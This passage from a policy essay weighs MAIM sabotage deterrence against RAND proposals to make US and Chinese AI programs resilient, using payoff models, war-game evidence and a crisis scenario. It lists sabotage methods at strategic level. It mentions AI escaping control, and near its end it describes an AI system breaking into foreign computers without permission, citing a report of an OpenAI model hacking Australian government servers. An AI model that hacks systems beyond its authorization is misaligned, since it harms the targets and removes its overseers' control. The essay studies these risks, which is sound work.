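They worry most about an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds a better one. Wildeford and Delaney had pointed out that China was only about six months behind the United States, so perhaps nobody would gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close.

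*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal version of the difference from nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives, so striking first pays only if the prize V satisfies

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of acting, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the first strike destroys the other side's arsenal. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success needs a prize of about 122. With a 10 percent chance it needs a prize of 9,100, so an arsenal that survives makes attacking absurd. In the paper's model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive work, nothing plays that role. The loser can't retaliate and ends up with almost nothing, and both sides suffer if the winner's AI escapes control. MAIM tries to fill the gap by letting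 the side that is behind interfere before the race ends.

### From espionage to air strikes

The threats rise in steps, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call an escalation ladder. A rival first spies on the project to learn how advanced it is. It may then sabotage the project covertly, for instance by degrading a training run, and after that openly launch cyberattacks on it. If the project continues, the rival can bomb data centers or their power supply, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down before the next.

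Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, lists some ways a state could sabotage an AI project. These include hiring criminals to cut fiber-optic cables and assassinating leading researchers. The most extreme is exploding nuclear weapons high above a country to wreck its electronics.

The proposal's supporters think AI projects are already vulnerable to sabotage. Training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most companies' security is poor, and Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money away from research. MAIM is therefore partly a forecast. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay presenting MAIM to a wider public, predicts that it will become the default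 as governments notice the danger.

The forecast fits the United States as a whole less well than it fits a company that relies heavily on one campus, as Anthropic seems to rely on New Carlisle.

MAIM is also a recommendation. Its proposers want governments to explain what would provoke each step of the ladder, put data centers far from cities so that fewer people would die in an attack, and accept inspections. They want governments to agree formally not to fortify data centers, much as the 1972 treaty limited missile defenses. They warn that even rumors of fortification could spread fear.

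### Why revealed resilience would break the regime

Either side can use deterrence by denial. A saboteur can discourage a project by making its owner expect it to fail, while the owner can discourage sabotage by making the saboteur expect the project to survive. These expectations can't both be right, so a convincing demonstration of resilience removes the threat on which MAIM depends.

Resilience takes away the mildest threats first. In the earlier example, a rival has to disable three of five equal campuses to match the delay from disabling one dominant campus. If the owner disperses its chips that way, a rival that could have caused the delay by hacking one cooling system must now either accept the project or consider a much bigger attack. If the owner has also shown observers that training continues when it disconnects a campus, the rival's leaders will know that the milder steps on the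 escalation ladder are nearly useless.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to react badly if a state hardens its AI project despite warnings and refuses to negotiate. They write that other states will then have ample confirmation of its "belligerent intentions" and could consider "sober next steps," which they don't specify. They also think a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. A U.S. demonstration of resilience meant for China could therefore frighten Russia more than China.

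How much hardening reveals about a state's intentions depends on how likely states that aren't seeking dominance are to do it too. Suppose a rival initially sees a 30 percent chance that a state is seeking dominance, and that 90 percent of states seeking dominance would harden their projects. If 60 percent of other states would also harden as a precaution, seeing a state harden should raise the rival's estimate only to 39 percent. If an agreement or a credible warning cut that 60 percent to 10, the estimate should rise to 79 percent. So hardening is poor evidence of hostility today, and the ban would make it better evidence. This is the most persuasive reason I can find for agreeing on a rule before states start hardening their projects. It also means that a state can't fairly treat hardening as proof of hostility while no such rule exists.

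Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Fordow supports their view of how rivals interpret hardening, because building a spare plant there made Iran look more dangerous. But Iran is a less encouraging example of deterrence, because it kept digging despite the attacks. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, unlike the two countries MAIM is mainly about.

### Ordinary protection or preparation for defiance

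Owners protect data centers for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Officials in the United Arab Emirates, for instance, considered dispersing and partly burying their AI campus because of Iranian attacks. But American companies are backing the project, so a Chinese planner could see this as an attempt to protect American AI from sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja object only to hardening "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation." This allows some protection, but how much depends on what the rival sees as a drastic escalation. A firmer rule would have to distinguish between measures that usually look alike.

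| Measure | Ordinary reason for it | Effect on sabotage | Visible to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare generators and cooling | Storms and power cuts | Attacks on utilities cause shorter outages | Mostly |
| Drone defenses | Terrorism and regional wars | Small attacks fail | Partly |
| Hidden backups of model weights | Fires and software faults | The owner can undo damage to a model | No |
| Training spread over several campuses | Too little power at any one site | The attacker has to hit several sites | The buildings are, but not how well they work together |
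| A large campus deep underground | Few | The attacker needs special weapons | While it is being dug |
| An undeclared campus | Protection against theft | The attacker may have no target | Not reliably |

Depth gives the clearest line between ordinary protection and hardening against sabotage. The risk of a hurricane or a truck bomb doesn't justify the cost of putting a gigawatt of computing under a mountain, and satellites can photograph the digging. One defender of MAIM, in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggests that a state could threaten to sabotage any project that tries to build a large underground data center. The restriction to large sites is important because many governments and banks keep their records in small protected ones. The two sides could set a limit in megawatts, but they would still disagree about what was inside a tunnel, as outsiders do about Pickaxe Mountain.

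Keeping computing power centralized works much worse. The same defender suggests that states might agree to do so even after it stops being necessary. But electricity shortages at single sites already push companies to spread out, so a ban on dispersal would prohibit much ordinary business. A rival also couldn't tell from satellite images whether several campuses were training a model together.

Delaney concludes that people who favor MAIM should not want AI companies to reach security level 5, the standard meant to withstand the best state hackers, because it would also keep out spies and saboteurs trying to monitor a project. Weaker security would make the weights easier for criminals and other governments to steal. It seems better for a state to declare where its large sites are but guard what is stored in them. Rivals would then know where to strike, though cyberattacks, the milder option,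 would be harder.

Rivals care most about what a data center is used for, since a hardened center for hospital records threatens nobody. But the same chips can serve customers in the morning and train a model in the afternoon, and only inspectors or very good spies could tell which one a site was doing.

The most practical rule would therefore cover data centers that are large, deeply buried and undeclared. But it would barely restrict dispersal, so states could comply and still become very hard to sabotage.

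### Delay without denial

Critics mainly doubt that sabotage works well enough to deter anyone. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and go back to an earlier saved version. He notes that Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. A similar attack on AI chips would have to work on different kinds of hardware with different operators, who could stop it by switching off the power. It would also be hard to hit enough sites with missiles and drones.

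In war games that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese players often sabotage each other's AI projects covertly. Both projects slow down, but he hasn't yet seen sabotage stop either one. He admits that the sample is limited.

A delay may be enough if the saboteur has a strong program of its own. MAIM is meant to stop one state from getting far ahead, so a Chinese attack that delayed an American project by five months would succeed if China was four months behind and used the time to catch up. Delaney makes a similar point about the time hardening would take. The argument fails if the Americans are also sabotaging China, and it doesn't apply to a country like Russia, which has no program that could catch up.

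A harder problem is that the more success is worth, the more reliable sabotage must be to deter a project. Suppose a project costs 10 and success is worth 100. Even if sabotage has an 80 percent chance of stopping the project, the expected gain from trying is still 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. The chance of sabotage working has to exceed 90 percent before the project stops being worthwhile. If success is worth 1,000, the chance has to exceed 99 percent. MAIM's supporters describe the prize as world dominance, and a prize that large makes it very hard for sabotage to deter. Abecassis concedes that cautious leaders might give up even if sabotage were less likely to work. If they don't, he expects that a saboteur would have to threaten broader harm, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. That would be a move from denial to punishment, which he thinks is more likely to escalate.

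Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A state that fears sabotage may avoid the riskiest methods, especially an intelligence recursion, or spend money on protection that it would have spent on research. This is a reasonable defense, but making a rival slower or more cautious is less than deterring it. Hendrycks and Khoja also count hardening as a benefit because it slows the rival down, yet they treat it as a provocation in the same argument.

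Wildeford and Delaney think the target could move training elsewhere, distribute it or put it underground. They also describe how the United States could refuse to accept MAIM by hardening its projects, making them difficult to understand from outside and committing in advance to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on what would provoke an attack.

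No rule about construction could prevent the last of these measures, a threat of all-out retaliation. MAIM's defender in the comments calls such a threat "effective hardening" and accepts that it is plausible, though destabilizing. The United States came close to making one in 2018, when it declared that it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja cite such warnings as proof that vague threats can deter, since nobody has taken down the American power grid. But if those warnings protect the grid, they may well protect the data centers connected to it, and so deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

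Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead and gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he sees a 60 percent chance that it attacks in ways that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three happen is about 25 percent. The figures are personal judgments, but they show where resilience would matter. In the five-campus example, even losing three campuses causes a delay of less than six months. If demonstrating this lowered both 60 percent figures to 40 percent, the chance that all three happen would fall to about 11 percent.

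### What rivals can observe

A saboteur also has to know when to act. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that the United States and China would often misjudge the timing. They can count chips and data centers, but better algorithms may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model built for much less than American developers were spending.

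Governments could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States attacks because it mistakes this for a surge toward superintelligence. In another, American spies miss an important new design and the United States does nothing. Each government would know that the other might panic, so both would have a reason to strike early, like Schelling's gunfighters. Arnold also expects states to spread false information that makes their programs look less advanced, to reduce the risk of sabotage. A government doing this could hardly hold a public drill to show how much of its training would survive an attack.

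Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Spies would indeed misjudge rival projects anyway, but a mistaken estimate does more harm where governments have come to accept sabotage as a normal response to a threatening project. Arnold worries about a breakthrough within days, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence.

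They also want inspections to give states better information about rival projects. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could begin with ordinary espionage and add inspections later. That might work while the projects are few and poorly guarded, but rivals also have the least reason to fear them then.

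Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centers. Both are easier to detect than automated research. But a large data center would then be a violation in itself, whereas MAIM's supporters want computing power to stay in such places so that rivals can sabotage it.

A state that let observers disconnect one of its campuses would give them some of the information Arnold thinks is missing, such as how much computing power the project can use at once. It would also make that information less useful to a saboteur.

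### Research and policy in 2026

More recently, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that nuclear powers would carry out the threat, at least for now. They write that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine one starting a war over apparently harmless research. But they think states might take the risk, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if a rival's AI was visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, their term for rapid self-reinforcing improvement. If so, the threat would be least believable in the early years, when a project is easiest to disrupt, and most believable after its owner has had time to disperse it.

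Other authors want to reduce the motive for sabotage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to abuse a decisive advantage over its rivals. It finds this very hard if rivals are sure that America will win and abuse its power, but more promising if they are uncertain, because modest reassurance might then avert a preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), from RAND, instead proposes making AI programs more resilient.

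No government appears to have adopted MAIM as official policy or formally rejected it, though a government preparing to sabotage a rival would have good reason not to say so. American politics has mostly moved away from it. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, which is close to what Hendrycks and his coauthors warn would provoke sabotage. In September 2026 President Trump was still declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He may have meant markets more than weapons, but a Chinese official couldn't be sure. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence.

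Experts who advise on American AI security also want AI projects to be less vulnerable. Gekker and colleagues drew on the views of more than 20 leaders from industry, government and other fields, who ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI systems as the most important priority. Their top ten also included tamper-resistant hardware to protect model weights. Both measures would make American projects harder to disrupt, and the United States could adopt them without seeking dominance.

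## The proposal that rivals make their AI programs hard to attack

Several RAND researchers want the United States and China to disperse and protect their AI programs, measures that MAIM's supporters would ban. They think both countries would be safer if neither could cripple the other's program. Their reasoning goes back to Wohlstetter, who argued while at RAND that only the weapons left after an attack should count.

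### RAND's case against threatening sabotage

The argument began in March 2025, when Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr responded to the MAIM proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They thought that even a believable threat of sabotage might not stop a determined rival, because giving up an AI program is about as bad as losing it to an attack. Under nuclear deterrence, a country keeps its cities by refraining from war, but a country that gives in to MAIM is certain to lose its program. If it defies the threat, it loses the program only if the sabotage works. This overstates the problem a little, since a country that complied with MAIM would give up its bid for dominance but could keep the rest of its AI industry.

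Mazarr's 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats their other main objections. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Spies are unlikely to learn enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, and leaders would have no obvious threshold for attacking. A country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could also use it to block the attack.

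The number of targets matters less than this suggests, because a single company may depend heavily on one or two sites. The objection about blocking an attack assumes that superintelligence would be decisive almost at once, which MAIM's supporters may believe but Mazarr himself doubts.

Rehman and colleagues also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotaging such an attempt is self-defense. That would be a fair answer if governments could tell which rivals were seeking dominance. Otherwise, a government may attack a country that had no such aim and sincerely believe it was acting in self-defense.

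### Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also learn as much as it could about foreign AI and keep investing so that it didn't fall far behind.

The most important part is resilience. Mazarr suggests concealing, dispersing and hardening parts of the AI program, defending them against physical and cyber attacks, and adding redundancy. He also wants wider society to prepare for AI-related disasters, such as terrorists using AI to design a germ, through stronger cybersecurity, public training and practice working with damaged systems.

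The promises are the weakest part. They face Fearon's commitment problem, and Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises to be enough. Delaney considers building the promise into the technology, so that American AI models would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to create new models without that safeguard. He expects the United States to be reluctant to accept such a strict limit, and China would still have to trust that the models followed the rule.

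Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, draws on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter the new weapons that a rival's AI might make possible. If the rival got ahead, surviving data centers alone might not be enough, but countermeasures would still be useful. They don't intend the strategy to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

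Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) had already examined how protection deters attacks. Protection has an advantage over threats of retaliation because the defenses are already in place when the rival decides whether to attack. But the owner has to pay for them in advance, and the attacker can choose whatever weak point remains. Mueller expects private companies to resist measures that make them less efficient. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience belongs at the core of a competitive AI strategy, which may be an easier case to make to these companies.

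Mueller also notes that denial works poorly against cheap attacks. If a year of delay is worth 10, as in the opening example, a cyberattack with a 10 percent chance of causing one is worth 1 on average. If each attempt costs a rival 0.5, it may keep trying every month. Threatening retaliation may not help, because the victim may not know who attacked. Resilience could therefore discourage missile strikes while hacking continued, though the hacking would do less harm.

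### Whether MAIM inverts nuclear deterrence

Mazarr claims that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War standoff, which rested on second-strike forces. MAIM instead depends on each side being able and ready to strike first.

This is historically accurate. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept the difference. They describe the nuclear comparison as a teaching aid and say their argument rests on the unique features of AI. Mazarr therefore has good reason not to count the Cold War's long peace as evidence for MAIM, but he still has to show that protected AI programs would be as stabilizing as hidden submarines.

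An AI program that survives an attack keeps improving, unlike a missile, which does nothing unless its owner decides to retaliate. That improvement may be exactly what the rival feared. If Chinese leaders think American AI will eventually find every submarine or stop every missile, protecting it would look to them more like fortifying a factory that makes missile shields than like hiding a submarine. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited such shields because they could make striking first advantageous.

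Mazarr says the aim is to preserve an ability to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. But a country can launch missiles after losing all its data centers, so its ability to retaliate depends on the survival of its nuclear arsenal, not its AI program. The Cold War analogy is therefore a better argument for protecting nuclear forces than for protecting AI programs, above all the nuclear forces of the country that is behind in AI. If Chinese leaders were sure that their missiles would survive anything American AI could invent, they would have much less reason to fear an AI program they couldn't destroy.

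In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence in a disarming first strike against a rival's nuclear forces. The defender can move its missiles unpredictably, build decoys and keep control systems off outside networks, and the attacker couldn't test its plan realistically before using it. Fearon also passes on a suggestion that, if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake.

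*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes the opposite, that the winner of the race will dominate the loser in every domain. Fearon has the better argument when forces are well protected, because an attacker that missed only a few warheads could lose several cities. But he admits that even a modest improvement in first-strike ability could lead states to take costly and dangerous countermeasures. Leaders also act on what they believe about AI, as Mueller stresses, so Fearon's reasoning won't calm a leader who is convinced that a superweapon is coming.

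### How faster AI research changes the argument

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. Scientists would still have to test discoveries and factories to make things, so no single moment would let one country dominate. He concedes this could change if a single profound threshold emerged. Hendrycks and Khoja think fully automated AI research could be that threshold, and point out that most of the leading AI companies are planning for it.

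Forecasts now give less support to the idea of a long, slow transition. In his 2025 chapter, Mueller didn't expect AGI before the 2030s and assumed that countries would need more than a few years after that to use it widely. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists described a workshop at which several experts said that forecast timelines had shortened, though estimates still varied widely. Participants thought governments should watch for systems that could automate much of research and development.

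The two countries could speed up together, so faster progress alone does not refute Mazarr. Suppose China is three months behind the United States. The table gives the American lead in months of progress at today's pace, again with invented numbers.

| American research speed | Chinese research speed | American lead after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 3 |
| Twice as fast | Twice as fast | 3 |
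| Twice as fast | Unchanged | 9 |
| Ten times as fast | Five times as fast | 33 |
| Ten times as fast | Unchanged | 57 |

Resilient Equilibrium could fail if one country speeds up much more than the other. Automated research could cause this, since a country with more chips can run more AI researchers. There is little sign of it so far, as Raschka measured a gap of three months between released models, but a company could have been much further ahead with models it hadn't released.

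Even if nobody pulls ahead, faster research makes each month of delay more valuable to an attacker. In the earlier example, losing three of five equal campuses delayed a training run by 150 days. If a year of delay is worth 10 to the attacker, those 150 days are worth about 4, which doesn't justify a strike whose drawbacks amount to 30 on the same scale. If automated research raises the value of a year to 100, the same delay is worth about 41, and the attacker strikes. Destroying only two campuses would cause a 67-day delay worth about 18, which still wouldn't justify a strike. A program that is resilient enough today could therefore become too vulnerable even if its buildings and the weapons aimed at them stay the same.

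Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume as Mueller and Fearon that the greatest risk comes from a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments don't know what their rivals can do. She thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable. If she is right, the gradual path that Mazarr expects would give both countries more time to misjudge each other as well as to build defenses.

### Hiding the program and proving that it would survive

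Mazarr wants the United States both to conceal parts of its AI program and to be transparent with China. He also wants better intelligence about Chinese AI, but that intelligence would get worse if China followed his advice about concealment.

A hidden campus also can't deter rivals who don't know about it. A rival that finds it may conclude that the owner was secretly trying to dominate, much as the hidden enrichment plant at Fordow made Iran look more dangerous. Mueller argues that a state cannot maximize both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals.

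He adds that many protective measures threaten nobody, because they give their owner little extra power to attack. This is true of spare generators and better ways to identify hackers, but less true of a secret campus with 100,000 chips, whose owner could be using it to design weapons.

Redundancy and dispersal fit Mazarr's goals better than concealment because they still work after the rival learns about them. If a country declared its large campuses and let observers disconnect one, it would give up the protection of hidden sites. But it could show that an attack would fail, and do so without appearing to hide a bid for dominance.

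### Two countries deciding whether to harden

Much of the disagreement between RAND and MAIM's supporters is about how countries rank four outcomes. Suppose two countries must each choose whether to harden their AI program, including through dispersal and redundancy, or leave it vulnerable, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers rank the outcomes for each country from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

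| What both countries believe | Both vulnerable | Both hardened | Hardening alone | Left vulnerable alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole control of advanced AI is a decisive prize | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | Both harden, though both would prefer not to |
| An unrestrained race could ruin everyone | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Trust decides |
| A fearful rival's attack is the main danger | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Both harden and gain |

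If both countries believe in a decisive prize, each most wants to be the only one to harden, so that it can race ahead safely and still sabotage its rival. Hardening gives it 4 instead of 3 if the other stays vulnerable, and 2 instead of 1 if the other hardens. Both therefore harden and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both stayed vulnerable. This prisoner's dilemma is the best case for MAIM's proposed agreement with inspections.

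*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) studies a similar trap, in which two countries choose whether to develop AGI faster but less safely. It finds that both are more likely to speed up when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks. If the risks seem larger, the countries may still speed up, but cooperation between them becomes more stable.

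Leaders who mainly fear losing control of AI might want both programs to stay vulnerable, so that either country could stop a reckless project. They would be less tempted to harden their own program while the rival's stayed vulnerable, because they don't want to win a race that could end in disaster. But they would still harden if they expected the other country to. If the numbers measure how much better one outcome is than another, a country should stay vulnerable only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

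That trust would be hard to build. Both countries would also need security strong enough to keep out non-state groups but weak enough to let rival governments in, a combination that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes.

The RAND paper's position is closest to the view that the main danger is an attack by a fearful rival. On that view, each country hardens its own AI program regardless of what the other does, and wants the other to do the same, much as Schelling thought Americans should welcome Soviet missile submarines. These preferences make sense only if a country can live with a rival AI program it can't destroy. That is easier to believe if Fearon is right about nuclear forces and neither country's research speeds up far more than the other's.

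Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the benefits and risks in the same way, but governments may not. Suppose American leaders mainly fear an attack, while Chinese leaders believe there is a decisive prize to be won. Both countries harden, which the Americans think is the best possible outcome, but the Chinese would rather both had stayed vulnerable. If China proposes an agreement to stay vulnerable, the United States will refuse, and Chinese leaders may take the refusal as proof that it wants to dominate. They couldn't check whether that was true by watching American construction sites, because a country with either belief would harden.

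## How announcing that an AI program cannot be stopped could lead to conflict

An AI program could lead two countries into a crisis that neither wanted. Suppose a government announces that no attack could stop its program. It plans to spread its chips evenly across five campuses, but 60 percent of the chips are still on one campus, and the move will take another nine months. A rival country's AI is about four months behind. The rival could strike before the move is finished, attack something else, harden its own program, or bargain.

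### How the rival might read the announcement

A government that announces its AI program cannot be stopped may mean to calm things down, since nobody needs to fear an attack that would fail. But a rival may wonder what the government is planning that would make it expect an attack. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. This was only one simulation, but the government might make the same mistake with similarly good intentions.

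The rival would also check the claim. Satellite images would show one campus much larger than the others and construction at the rest, so analysts would conclude that the claim was false but would probably be true within a year.

The government could also be wrong about its own program. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had already compromised it. If the rival had hacked software that all five campuses shared, both governments could be confident of winning.

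The danger also depends on how close the program seems to AGI. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) divides the race into four phases, including one in which a single state is about to reach AGI, but says the phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe AGI's arrival. The rival might then have to guess how much time it had left to act.

### Striking before the move is finished

Assume, as in the earlier example of faster AI research, that a year of delay is worth 100 to the rival and a strike costs it 30. The owner's next training run needs 100 days with all its chips.

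| When the rival destroys the largest campus | Delay | Value of the delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 150 days | 41 | +11 |
| After the move | 25 days | 7 | −23 |

The rival's time to strike is therefore running out, and the owner has just announced this. But the loss of 30 doesn't include the risk of nuclear war. If the rival counts a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000, a 1.1 percent chance of one cancels the gain of 11.

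Leaders would be more willing to take that chance if they thought losing the race meant losing everything. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent.

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises provide some evidence that people reason this way. The players act as a committee of senior American security officials and recommend a response to a crisis involving advanced AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who saw an advantage in moving first wanted more aggressive action.

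Girven counts 52 two-hour sessions in a year of these exercises, drawn from nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. But more sessions don't remove the main limit, which is that the players aren't risking their own cities. The players also represent only the American government, while the rival in this crisis could be China.

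Exercises show how participants reason, but they do not predict what states will do. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that much of a wargame's value lies in showing how and why players make their decisions.

According to a RAND newsletter, an article by other RAND researchers (Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak) examines six ways AI could contribute to a war, including shifts in the balance of power, and concludes that it probably won't. A missile strike on a nuclear-armed state's largest data center seems the least likely of the rival's options, though it would be the most dangerous.

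### Attacking something else

Once the owner has spread out its chips, the rival would look for something that all five campuses need, such as the chip supply. If damage to a chip factory delayed the owner's next model by 180 days, the delay would be worth 49 to the rival, more than it could gain by destroying the largest campus today. Spreading chips over more campuses would not prevent such a delay.

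The rival would be more likely to attack the chip supply if it had a separate supply of its own, because otherwise the attack would hurt its own companies too. The chip factory might also be in a third country, and attacking it would then bring that country's government and its allies into the conflict.

Power grids are an easier target for hackers. By cutting the power, a rival could stop several campuses at once and deny responsibility. But the power cut could also affect homes and hospitals, and the campuses' owner might treat it as an act of war. The rival would be most tempted if the campuses had little backup power.

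A rival state could also threaten or kill leading researchers, as Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists. This would be more likely if the program relied on knowledge that only a few people had. Killing civilians in a nuclear-armed country would carry a high risk of retaliation, and it might do little to slow a program with several trained teams.

Finally, the rival could attack things unrelated to AI, the last step on MAIM's escalation ladder. Abecassis considers using such attacks to force a state to accept inspections. He calls the idea seemingly unprecedented and notes that states have reason to resist blackmail. A rival might still try it if it had no way left to damage the AI program itself, so making the program resilient could expose the state's ports or satellites to attack.

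The rival might try covert sabotage before any of these. In the war games that Abecassis described, sabotage slowed AI projects but never halted them, even when players could use missiles. One of the exercises he names is based on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI speeds up its own development. A participant's account, *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, describes a game with about a dozen people, one of whom played the whole AI safety community. In a game that small, how much damage sabotage does may depend on the organizers' assumptions. Abecassis's observation is therefore better evidence that players turn to sabotage than that real sabotage would fail.

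Resilience removes these milder options first. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a regime like MAIM would be dangerously unstable if only the threat of missile strikes were left. In their example, a state fires on a data center because it wrongly believes its opponent is training its most advanced AI there. The opponent's efforts to hide its work may have caused the mistake.

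But a rival that loses its mild options doesn't have to use the severe ones. It may accept the program, particularly if it can build one that is just as hard to stop.

### Copying the policy

A rival with a strong AI industry would probably start dispersing its own program, whatever else it did. Dispersal takes money and engineering time, but much less than a war would. Dispersing isn't a realistic option for every country, however. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it can't otherwise compete.

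If one country copied the other's resilience, both could be safer once both programs were resilient. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest game, both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage.

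Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. A country that sabotages alone gets 4 and its victim gets 1. If both programs were so resilient that sabotaging alone brought only 2.5, a country that expected the other to hold back would have no reason to sabotage it.

Getting there is the dangerous part. Root finds that adding "wonder weapons," repeated play or the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. The effect of repeated play is surprising, since repetition often helps players cooperate. Cooperation becomes possible again when he adds risks that both countries share, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. These results depend on the payoffs he assumes, and leaders in Washington and Beijing may see them differently.

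Copying could also turn into a race. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that foreign governments might develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep up with the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such a race is in nobody's interest and that when one country starts racing, its opponent becomes more likely to race.

The model starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races to develop AI and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. It then lowers the payoff for a mutual race to 1, because hurried development raises the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the winner may not get far enough ahead to dominate.

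Even with those changes, a country never does worse by racing. It gets 3 either way if its opponent holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its opponent races. So the argument also depends on their claim that cooperation brings extra benefits. If those benefits raise the value of mutual restraint to 4, a country should hold back when it thinks its opponent is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. An announcement that lowered this estimate from 60 percent to 40 percent could therefore start a race, even if the government that made it only wanted to prevent an attack.

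### Bargaining

The rival has the most bargaining power during the nine months before the move is finished, because its threat to strike is still plausible. The rival would be more likely to negotiate if the owner had something to offer. Mueller suggests transparency or technology sharing to make an attack less attractive.

There is already a channel for such talks. AI was among the subjects of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

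Talking uses up the time that gives the rival its bargaining power, so the rival would probably ask the owner to stop moving chips until the talks ended. That would leave the owner vulnerable for longer. The owner could instead keep moving chips but agree to limit the size of its training runs. It would then lose part of its lead, and the rival would need a way to check that it was keeping to the limit.

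### When nobody can shut the program down

In the crisis described so far, the owner controls its AI. Suppose that in the fifth month the system starts breaking into foreign computers without permission. Something like this has already happened on a smaller scale. According to The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), news broke during Xi's September visit that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers.

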